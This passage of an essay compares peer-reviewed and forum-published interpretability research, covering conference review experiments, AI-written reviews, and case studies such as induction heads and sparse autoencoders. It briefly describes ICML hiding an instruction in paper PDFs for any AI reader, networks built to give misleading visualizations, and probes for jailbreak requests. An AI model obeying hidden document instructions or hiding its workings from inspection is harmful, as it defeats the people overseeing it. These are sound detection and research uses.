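where *f* is the quality that all the reviewers agree on, *b* is how generous this reviewer generally is, and *e* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The three parts varied by 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. After a correction for generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from personal opinion.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the people who had overseen the split papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, respondents said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement.

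In other splits, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS had planned to accept a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for such flaws, including one that a committee had chosen as a highlight of the conference. If only one committee had reviewed each paper, some of those four would probably have been published with their flaws. The experiment can't show how many flaws both committees missed.

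Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, higher-scoring ones tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising good ones. Although citations measure influence rather than correctness, the result suggests that readers of an unreviewed site lose some protection from weak work but little guidance about which of the good papers matter most.

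Flawed papers also get through peer review and even win attention at conferences, according to *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations. In one of its examples, artificial networks seemed to develop the same internal representations as circuits in the brain, but later work showed that the researchers had subtly built these representations in. Reviewers also missed the major bugs that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code of an ICLR 2025 paper.

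### Manuscripts before and after review

Comparing a manuscript with its published version also shows what reviewers contribute. A comparison of 93 reports of medical trials found relatively few changes between versions, but most of the changes that reviewers had asked for improved the report. In 27 cases, authors added or clarified how they had assigned patients to treatments and who knew the assignments. Reviewers had many omissions to point out, since 38% of the reports didn't describe how the researchers had generated the random sequence, and 90% gave no details of the trial's protocol.

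This kind of comparison measures how well authors describe their work, but not whether their results are true. If a manuscript barely changes, it may have been good already, or its reviewers may have been careless.

The medical figures apply only roughly to interpretability. Most trials follow a standard design, so reviewers can check for known faults. Interpretability researchers often invent their own methods, and many of their mistakes are in code that reviewers don't run. Both differences should make errors harder to catch. But review could also change the substance of a machine learning paper more, because reviewers can ask for another experiment and often get it within weeks. That is rarely possible with a clinical trial.

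It is also harder to tell who deserves credit for a change. The correction to the equations in Google DeepMind's paper on gated sparse autoencoders came from Marks's comment on the Alignment Forum, but someone who compared the first preprint with the NeurIPS version might credit peer review.

None of these comparisons measures what authors do differently because they expect their work to be reviewed. An author who knows a reviewer will ask for a baseline may run it before submitting. ICLR's chairs count this incentive among the main purposes of review. Someone writing for a forum may feel the same pressure from its readers, but that pressure probably depends more on which readers they have in mind.

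### Reviewing in 2025 and 2026

The NeurIPS experiments took place before AI could write a passable paper or review. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting. AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, which would be about three times the 2026 total.

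When a conference triples its number of reviewers, the number of experts among them can't grow as fast. ICLR's chairs write that people early in their careers may not yet recognise common mistakes in experimental design. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference.

Many reviewers now use AI for some or all of the work. The AI-detection company Pangram scanned the ICLR 2026 reviews and classified 21% as entirely AI-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR used two detectors of its own and told area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of a group of papers, which reviews both had flagged. It left them to decide whether a flagged review was poor, since a reviewer might have used AI only to polish the wording.

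In 2026, ICML checked whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were keeping to that agreement. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. Software picked the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The check caught 506 reviewers, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose submission depended on their serving as reviewers.

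The organisers expected to catch only careless offenders, and they probably missed many others. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted using AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) also reports an experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers to either the ban or a rule allowing limited help from AI. The choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but some reviewers broke their promise not to use AI, which blurred the difference between the groups, and similar decisions don't show whether one group found more errors.

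ICLR checked submissions for references to papers that don't exist, a common product of careless AI use. Its software also flagged genuine references, such as papers whose titles had been translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged submission. ICLR rejected every submission with a confirmed fake reference. False references are among the easiest errors to verify, but checking for them still took special software and a lot of volunteers' time.

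That year, someone also exploited a fault in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many ICLR submissions. After reports of threats and attempts at collusion, ICLR froze the discussion between authors and reviewers and restored the scores to what they had been before the discussion. New area chairs then had to guess how the discussion would have ended. Public discussion is one of the main advantages of ICLR's process, so for many papers that year's reviews lost part of their value.

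For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, at most one of which may have no author qualified to review. Of the 2026 papers with no qualified author, ICLR rejected a quarter without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a committee member. The chairs say they chose a limit over a ban because some of these papers were excellent.

For 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI-written review of their own papers. For 2027, it makes submissions public under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. LessWrong's moderators had a similar worry when they restricted AI-written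 text. STOC's 2027 rules restrain authors partly in the way forums always have, by letting everyone see who wrote a bad submission.

### Earlier work that nobody cited

Reviewers also point authors to research they may not have read. Interpretability researchers who published only on their own sites and forums often did not get this help, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the consequences in their history of the field.

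They describe two communities that studied language models with little contact between them. From about 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, examined what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning. These researchers started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their main conference, ACL, added an interpretability track in 2020.

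Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, with image classifiers. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, and Olah used the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from them. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already spent years studying neurons, attention heads and internal representations in those models. Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they were worried about the risks of advanced AI.

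Until mid-2023, this newer community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers that few NLP researchers looked at. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these researchers didn't know the community existed. Its members may have taken NLP researchers' silence on the forums for lack of interest. A conference would have put both groups' papers in front of some of the same reviewers and published them in proceedings that both groups could search.

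The complaints began once the newer work reached a wider audience. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had not engaged with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year to reinvent probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a model's internal activity.

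Activation patching is a well-documented case. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies part of the model's internal activity from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that part carries information about the location. In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda attributed the technique to the ROME paper, published the same year by Kevin Meng and colleagues. But Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2020, as had Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

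A two-year difference in a citation can matter because newcomers used guides like this one to decide what to read. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the language model reading lists in popular tutorials often began with work from 2021 or 2022. Someone who followed those lists would have missed the earlier papers and whatever their authors had learned about the technique's limits.

Probing is an example of how this could affect results as well as credit. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that, without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. People who knew this work could have expected the similar result that Heap and colleagues got with sparse autoencoders in 2025, although Anthropic's team had already compared trained and randomised models in 2023.

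Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and much of their evidence for the complaints is social media posts. They don't count how often authors missed earlier work or compare that rate with the rate in reviewed papers. Peer reviewers can miss earlier work too. When two committees at NeurIPS in 2021 reviewed the same papers, one sometimes overlooked similar earlier work that the other found. A forum can correct a missing citation faster, as happened with the post on refusal by Arditi and his co-authors, but that correction depended on a critic who knew the earlier paper and also read LessWrong. Few people did both because the two communities were separate.

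The newer group also made contributions that NLP researchers valued. Earlier work had described predictable attention heads one at a time, while the research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the group with much of the field's growth and popularity.

### Reasons for staying outside, and the replies

Speed was an obvious attraction of the forums, but researchers can avoid most of a conference's delay by posting a preprint and submitting the same paper for review. ACL's preprint policy once discouraged some interpretability researchers from submitting there, but ACL has since changed it.

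Researchers who worried about AI risk also found their audience on the forums, where a post reached people who shared their aims and might build on the work the same week. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit to NLP venues anyway, arguing that they and NLP researchers would benefit from common conferences even if they disagreed about methods. BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion with them in 2023.

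Some people in the AI alignment community opposed publication itself. They argued that someone who understands how a network performs a task may also see how to build a more capable and more dangerous network. A company could use that knowledge immediately, while the benefits for safety might take much longer to arrive.

This is a reason for secrecy and does little to justify choosing a public forum over a conference, because AI developers can read both. It better justifies the private chat servers and invitation-only workshops. An author might still see a forum as a compromise, since a paper at a large conference gets more attention from people who build models.

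Others in the community called for more contact with academics. Secrecy carries its own risks for safety, because outsiders can't test a finding they haven't seen, and people may come to rely on a method that doesn't work. The danger of publishing also varies a lot between findings. A description of one circuit in GPT-2 gives a developer very little to use, whereas an explanation of why training wastes computing power might be worth money immediately. Deciding case by case makes more sense than keeping everything private, though researchers then have to predict how others will use their work.

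Since 2023, mechanistic interpretability has moved into the large machine learning conferences. Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 was an early example. In 2024 the field got its own workshop at ICML, where the speakers included established NLP researchers. By then many other NLP researchers had started calling their own work "mechanistic", partly because the field was attracting students and funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that the field hadn't moved into the specialist NLP venues, where reviewers would be most likely to recognise a reinvented method.

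The workshop returned at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML in 2026. Submissions more than doubled in the seven months between the two, and a noticeable share looked like careless AI-written work. The chairs, though specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They rejected the clearest cases themselves, but reviewers still complained about the time they spent on the rest.

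## Have findings released without review held up?

Experiments with planted errors and duplicate committees test peer review in general, but they don't show whether the findings interpretability researchers rely on have held up. Six cases allow a rough comparison of reviewed and unreviewed work. Each involves a finding that many researchers use, that came out through an identifiable channel, and that other people later tested. Four were released without review: the logit lens, Nanda's analysis of grokking, induction heads, and sparse autoencoders. Distill's "Feature Visualization" article and the ROME paper on where language models store facts were peer reviewed.

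### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In August 2020 the LessWrong user nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT*, which introduced a way to read a language model's unfinished predictions. This logit lens is a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens. It takes the step that turns the final layer's activity into word scores and applies it earlier in the model. Leaving out a rescaling,

*scores* = *U* × *h*

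where *h* is the activity at an intermediate layer and *U* is the model's own last step. In GPT-2, the results looked like successive drafts. After "GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer guessed "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive".

Readers soon corrected part of the post. nostalgebraist had written that the model discards its input almost at once, because after the first layer the activity looked much more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had measured this with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions but isn't a true distance, since it gives different values in the two directions. A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed this out, and Gurkenglas and another reader suggested measuring from the input as well. With that measurement, the change after the first layer was far smaller. nostalgebraist added a section calling the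 original picture misleading and credited both readers at the top of the post.

The post also explained how the lens could fail. A model could rotate its internal representation at every layer without losing any information, and applying *U* to the middle layers would then produce nonsense. In May 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, and found that it extracted little of use there. A note at the top of the original post links to this work and mentions a variant that "dramatically helps with interpreting some models", but does not say outright that the original version had failed on them.

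Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues tested the logit lens more widely in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). On one example with a GPT-Neo model, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It also did poorly on two newer models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input word. Even where it seemed to work, it was systematically biased towards some words over others, by around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of the GPT-Neo model, where 0 would mean no bias. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small model and a much larger one from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

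Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It translates each layer's activity before applying the last step:

*scores* = *U* × (*Ah* + *b*)

Training fits *A* and *b* separately for each layer so that the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicted better and had much less bias. In experiments that disabled parts of the model's activity, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to affect the model's output.

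But a lens trained to predict the final answer may show that answer too early. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from Anthropic's workspace paper that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. They also warn that both lenses show only what someone can read from a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. The tuned lens may therefore be a worse guide to a model's reasoning than the logit lens, even though it is a better guide to the model's likely output.

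The choice of lens matters for some questions and not others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that very common words dominate the early layers' top predictions under the tuned lens but are a minority under the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other in an exploratory test on 100 prompts and found no significant effect on its results.

A reviewer in 2020 could have spotted the misuse of KL divergence, as readers did. The bigger problem was harder to find because GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT didn't exist yet. At most, a reviewer could have asked for a test on another model, and nostalgebraist ran one unprompted nine months later. The author also kept updating the original, which is fortunate because more than 60 later forum posts and comments link to it.

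### Grokking

In August 2022 Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of grokking on the Alignment Forum. Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, starts getting new ones right as well. Their network took two numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to give the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 113. They found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It gave each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

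cos(*w*₁(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + cos(*w*₂(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + …

where each *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as possible. For a wrong answer, the cosines partly cancel.

ICLR accepted a fuller version, with three more authors, about five months later. Its central claim had not changed. In mid-2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at MIT reported in "The Clock and the Pizza" that networks with a somewhat different design can solve the same kind of problem with a second algorithm. They named this algorithm the pizza and the original one the clock.

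Nanda and Lieberum's account of their own network therefore held up. The later work disproved the wider assumption that any network learning this task would end up with the same method. ICLR's reviewers would have had to ask for networks with different attention mechanisms to discover this, a reasonable request but an unusual one for a paper that had already explained its network in such detail.

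### Induction heads

Induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, first appeared in Anthropic's work on very small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that they might also account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means using earlier parts of a text to do better on later parts. Olsson and colleagues measured it as

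*improvement* = prediction error at the 50th token − prediction error at the 500th

where a token is a word or word fragment. (They subtracted in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 models during training and included more than 50,000 tests in which an attention head was disabled. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early in training, and most of the improvement in the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text came in the same period. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement moved too.

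*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* is unusually clear about how far its evidence goes. Its tables rate each argument separately for small and large models. They rate the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models but "medium, correlational" for large models. The paper also calls the results of disabling heads "only suggestive" for small models with MLP layers, which process each word separately between attention steps.

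Two outsiders whom Anthropic invited to comment had repeated parts of the work. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' attention with simple rules and measured how much of their effect remained. An exact rule for the first head in the pair recovered 99%. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and allowing for longer patterns added another 10 percentage points, leaving roughly a quarter of its effect unexplained. Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These were good checks that the heads exist and work roughly as Anthropic described, but they didn't test the claim about large models.

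*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports the account of how induction heads form. A small model trained on an artificial task improved suddenly at the same time as induction circuits formed.

The larger claim did less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which two other groups had described in 2023. These heads carry a compact summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then gave one head the average output it has on proper prompts, and scored it by

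*score* = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without)

A high score means that this head alone brings back some of the missing information about the task.

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing the function vector heads badly hurt accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, and removing induction heads seemed to hurt it too. Because the two groups of heads behave in similar ways, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

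The pattern reversed on Anthropic's own measure. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think their results conflict with earlier work mainly because the measures differ. Model size also matters, since both kinds of head had a similar effect on accuracy in their smallest model.

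Olsson and colleagues had explained that "in-context learning" has both meanings, that learning a task from examples is the more popular one, and that they would use the other. The weak point was their claim that the two go together on average. An ordinary reviewer could have asked them to check this by measuring accuracy on tasks, but could not have asked them to control for function vector heads, which nobody had described yet.

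Peer reviewers didn't catch the overlap in later work either. In 2023, ACL accepted a paper by Hritik Bansal and colleagues which found that removing induction heads hurts accuracy on tasks with examples, as Yin and Steinhardt's first test also found. The correction came almost three years after Anthropic's paper.

Induction heads may still be important for how models acquire the ability. They appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

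### Sparse autoencoders

In their interim report of December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge claimed success only on invented features. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported features from a small language model in October 2023, and Nanda's replication supported it. By mid-2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both applied the method to very large models.

Nobody could check the features against a list of the model's true ones, because no such list exists. Google DeepMind's team therefore asked whether autoencoders could help with a practical task, detecting harmful user requests, including requests in forms that the detector hadn't seen in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the comparison, which used Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, on the Alignment Forum in March 2025.

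The simplest detector is a linear probe, which calculates

*score* = *w* · *x* + *b*

from the model's activity *x* and flags the request if the score is high enough. Training sets *w* and *b* from labelled examples. The rival detectors used the same kind of sum, but with only one or a few of the autoencoder's features in place of *x*. Smith and colleagues hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental quirks of the training examples, and so would cope better with new kinds of request.

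The training set had 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests came with "jailbreaks", wording meant to trick a model into complying, and some innocent ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 test examples came from different datasets and used different tricks. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, but about 20 could. Those 20 also did well on similar new examples but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

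In another test, a linear probe that saw only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information. The team did find the autoencoder useful for debugging, because it revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as text ending in brackets, that a detector could have used instead of harmfulness to tell them apart. Fixing these differences may have slightly favoured the linear probe, since it could otherwise have relied on them.

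The team concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, though it didn't call them useless. It moved its own research elsewhere and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them.

Marks, who had worked on applications of autoencoders, disputed what the test showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because nobody has shown that a detector with only a few sensible inputs works better on new data. Another commenter objected that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined, whereas an autoencoder is meant to find whatever concepts the model has. They suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do next.

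Marks's objection is a good reason not to judge autoencoders on this test alone. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had also changed direction because of failures at other tasks, known flaws in the features, and a lack of convincing successes. These reasons make the decision easier to defend, but it was a judgement about where to spend effort, and other teams could reasonably decide differently.

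Independent work pointed the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, an ICML 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that adding autoencoders to a set of simple detectors didn't consistently improve results. The researchers had published more hopeful results on LessWrong a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post announcing the paper, describes the new results as "substantially more negative" and says that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a strong simple alternative.

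One reason for using autoencoders was that neurons seemed too messy for tracing circuits. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies had tested neurons unfairly, because they used an MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, switching to the neurons alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders.

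Arora and colleagues tested how well a circuit accounts for a model's choice between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and calculated

*faithfulness* = (*C* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

where *C* is how strongly the model prefers the right verb with only the circuit intact, *E* is its preference with everything averaged out, and *M* is its normal preference. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 200 neurons came close to this.

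They also traced how a model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of Anthropic's best-known examples. From 257 influential neurons, they picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found using its own features in another model. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The study therefore supports Anthropic's finding about the steps in the computation, but suggests that Anthropic's tools may not be needed to find them.

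*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) reached a more balanced conclusion. Piotrowski works at Anthropic and is a main author of its circuit-tracer library. The two researchers examined 13 open transcoders, which are used to trace circuits. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. Most other features changed from one training run to the next.

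They first reproduced Ameisen and colleagues' finding that neurons make a worse replacement for the model's own layers than learned features do. With a small learned correction, neurons became better than learned features at preserving the model's predictions, but not at reconstructing its activity. Transcoder features were also still better at capturing very specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right phrase, compared with almost none for neurons.

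*Towards Monosemanticity* originally showed that an autoencoder finds features people can understand. That result has held up better than the hope that these features are the model's basic units. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) fails autoencoders on reproducibility, which is consistent with the differences between training runs. Even on invented features, Korznikov and colleagues got far less encouraging results than the 2022 report, though they used different artificial data.

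An ordinary reviewer could have asked for these comparisons in 2023, because linear probes were years old and neurons needed no extra training. But peer review didn't settle the matter. ICLR accepted the similar paper by Cunningham and colleagues for 2024, and conferences accepted many more papers on autoencoders before anyone published the comparison with neurons.

### Two findings that went through review

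Distill published "Feature Visualization", by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, in November 2017. The method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it to activate a chosen part of an image classifier as strongly as possible. The article argued that this separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs.

About three years later, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how much the images help people. Participants saw images that activate one part of a network strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With ordinary photographs as the examples, included as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time. In a follow-up study, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues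 asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than real photographs did.

In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks that classify photographs normally but produce misleading visualizations. A determined developer could therefore hide what a network does. This doesn't show that visualizations of a network that hasn't been manipulated are wrong, but the researchers also found that ordinary networks process the synthetic images in these visualizations quite differently from photographs.

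The article's practical advice on making clear images has held up. Its reviewers could have asked for an experiment with human readers, which needs no special access to the network, but machine learning reviewers rarely requested such experiments in 2017.

The ROME paper, by Kevin Meng and colleagues, passed review at NeurIPS in 2022. It used a technique called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its representation of "Space Needle", and restored one piece of internal activity at a time. For each piece, they measured

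*effect* = P("Seattle", with the piece restored) − P("Seattle", with nothing restored)

The MLP layers with the largest effects were in the middle of the model. Meng and colleagues then edited a middle layer and got the model to say the Space Needle was somewhere else. They took this as evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in January 2023. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing gives the largest effect for that fact. They found almost no relationship between the two. Success depended heavily on which layer they edited, but knowing the tracing result for a particular fact barely improved their predictions of whether the edit would work.

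The editing method works, and causal tracing measures something real. The mistake was to treat the editing method's success as confirmation of causal tracing. A careful reviewer could have asked for a fact-by-fact comparison, since the authors already had both tools. The preprint had been online since February 2022, so people could read and build on it for months before NeurIPS made a decision.

### False results and broad readings

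| Finding | Release and checks | What a later test found | Time until the test, and who did it | Could a reviewer have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | LessWrong, August 2020; readers' comments | Fails on several other models | 9 months, the author; 31 months, Belrose and colleagues | Only partly, since most of those models came later |
| Tuned lens | Preprint, March 2023 | Skips intermediate steps | 40 months, Anthropic | Probably, from the way it is trained |
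| Grokking | Alignment Forum, August 2022; then ICLR | Some networks use another algorithm | About 10 months, Zhong and colleagues | Yes, with extra networks |
| Induction heads | Transformer Circuits, March 2022; two invited replications | Other heads matter more for learning tasks from examples | 35 months, Yin and Steinhardt | The choice of measure, yes; the overlap between heads, no |
| Sparse autoencoders | Forum, December 2022; Transformer Circuits, October 2023, with outside readers and a replication | Simple probes do better at one task; neurons give equally small circuits | 17 months after the second release, Smith and colleagues; 27 months, Arora and colleagues | Yes, by asking for simpler alternatives |
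| Feature visualization | Distill, November 2017, after review | Photographs help people more | About 3 years, Borowski and colleagues | Yes, by asking for an experiment with people |
| ROME | Preprint, February 2022; then NeurIPS | Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it | 11 months, Hase and colleagues | Probably |

Hardly any of these findings turned out to be simply false. The clearest errors were smaller: nostalgebraist's description of the input as vanishing, and the belief that circuits made of neurons must be much larger than circuits made of learned features. Readers could find the first error by thinking about the measure, much as Marks later found the faulty equation in DeepMind's autoencoder paper. Correcting the second took new experiments and more than two years.

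In most of the cases, the researchers' result was true of the system they studied, but people read it too broadly. Sometimes the researchers encouraged this. nostalgebraist's post presented an observation about GPT-2 as a guide to how "GPT-2/3/etc" work. Olsson and colleagues were much more careful, but people who built on their paper often left out its caveats. Yin and Steinhardt themselves say the paper studied induction heads "as the mechanism behind" in-context learning, although it offers this only as a hypothesis for large models.

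The two reviewed findings give little sign that review reduces this kind of error, even though reviewers can make authors narrow a claim. Distill's reviewers accepted a causal claim that had not been tested on people, and NeurIPS accepted ROME's argument that a model stores a fact where editing can change it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests that researchers treat a claim as confirmed only after it has also passed tests on unfamiliar kinds of input. This stricter rule would have helped with some of the cases, but a claim can pass many such tests on one model and still fail on another.

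### The case that speed helped

Other researchers could start checking these findings early. Readers corrected the logit lens post in its comments, and the first replications of induction heads appeared with the paper. A conference might well have rejected the December 2022 report on autoencoders because it was inconclusive for real models. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted it anyway, so other groups learned about a promising method while they were still choosing what to work on.

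The forums also made it easy to publish failures. DeepMind published its negative results in a collection of notes that the team didn't think would make a good paper. LessWrong's moderators featured the post, partly because it reported a negative result and explained how the team had changed its plans in response. Other groups could take both into account straight away.

Conferences also publish negative results, which weakens the argument. ICML accepted the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose conclusions were similar. A preprint would also have let people start early. The forums added a place for results too small or awkward for a paper, and a comment section where Marks could argue with the team about what its results meant.

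Some of the notes also came out with less checking than usual. DeepMind's post introduced a penalty meant to discourage features that are active too often. When a reader questioned it, one of the authors agreed that it might be doing something undesirable. The author wrote that the team would probably have checked it further if it had been continuing with autoencoders, but thought it better to release the idea than not. Releasing less-checked work is sensible if readers know about it, and the post had already warned that the penalty might be targeting the wrong thing.

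### The case that speed did harm

Autoencoders are the best evidence that publishing without review has done harm. Researchers at several companies and universities spent much of 2024 improving them, often by making the reconstruction more accurate for a given number of active features. There was no good evidence until later that a basic linear probe did better at a task people cared about. If DeepMind's team is right that the field over-invested in autoencoders, the field misspent a large share of its researchers' time.

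The early post by Kantamneni and colleagues is a smaller example. Its hopeful results on using autoencoders for detection disappeared under tougher comparisons a few months later. The authors corrected themselves quickly and prominently, but some readers may have seen only the first post.

Publishing quickly doesn't guarantee that useful warnings reach people, either. A commenter on DeepMind's negative results pointed to a 2023 forum post that compared several simple ways to find directions in a model's activity. One of the simplest, subtracting the average activity for one class of examples from the average for another, had worked very well for both classifying text and changing the model's behaviour. The commenter thought these results should have received more attention, but autoencoders were new and exciting at the time.

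It's less clear that review would have prevented this. Reviewers of *Towards Monosemanticity* might have demanded comparisons with linear probes, but a preprint would still have come out in October 2023 and attracted the same interest. Review would have slowed the field down only if Anthropic had kept the work private until reviewers were satisfied, which few machine learning researchers do. Reviewers also often share the enthusiasm for a new method, so review may not reduce it.

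Not all the unreviewed findings were produced quickly. Anthropic's study of induction heads involved a huge number of experiments. Its main weakness was the choice of what to measure, and another few months of the same experiments probably wouldn't have revealed that weakness.

### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

Six cases are too few to answer the question, and the rule for choosing them excludes findings that nobody used and findings that readers refuted in the first week. Forums may produce many more false results than conferences do, but if researchers ignore most of them, the remaining findings will look about as reliable as conference papers. The opposite is also possible, since conferences publish thousands of papers that nobody tests.

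The findings also got very different amounts of scrutiny. Anthropic's papers attract replications within weeks because many people want to build on them. An unknown author's forum post might contain a worse mistake that nobody looks for. When researchers find more problems in famous work, they may only have looked harder. Fame can also reduce scrutiny if readers trust a well-known team and repeat its claims without checking.

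The channels differ in who uses them. Anthropic's site publishes only its own researchers and their collaborators, who have plenty of computing power and experienced colleagues, so their work might hold up well however it was published. nostalgebraist's post is a useful exception, since the method it introduced became a standard tool without a company behind it.

A small group of people did much of the testing. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the tuned lens paper, the test of induction heads, the study of neurons and the ICLR version of the grokking analysis. He had corresponded with Olsson and colleagues about induction heads before they published. Lieberum replicated part of the induction heads work and co-wrote the grokking post. If a few people like these had worked on something else, some of the corrections might have come years later or not at all, whatever the publication channel.

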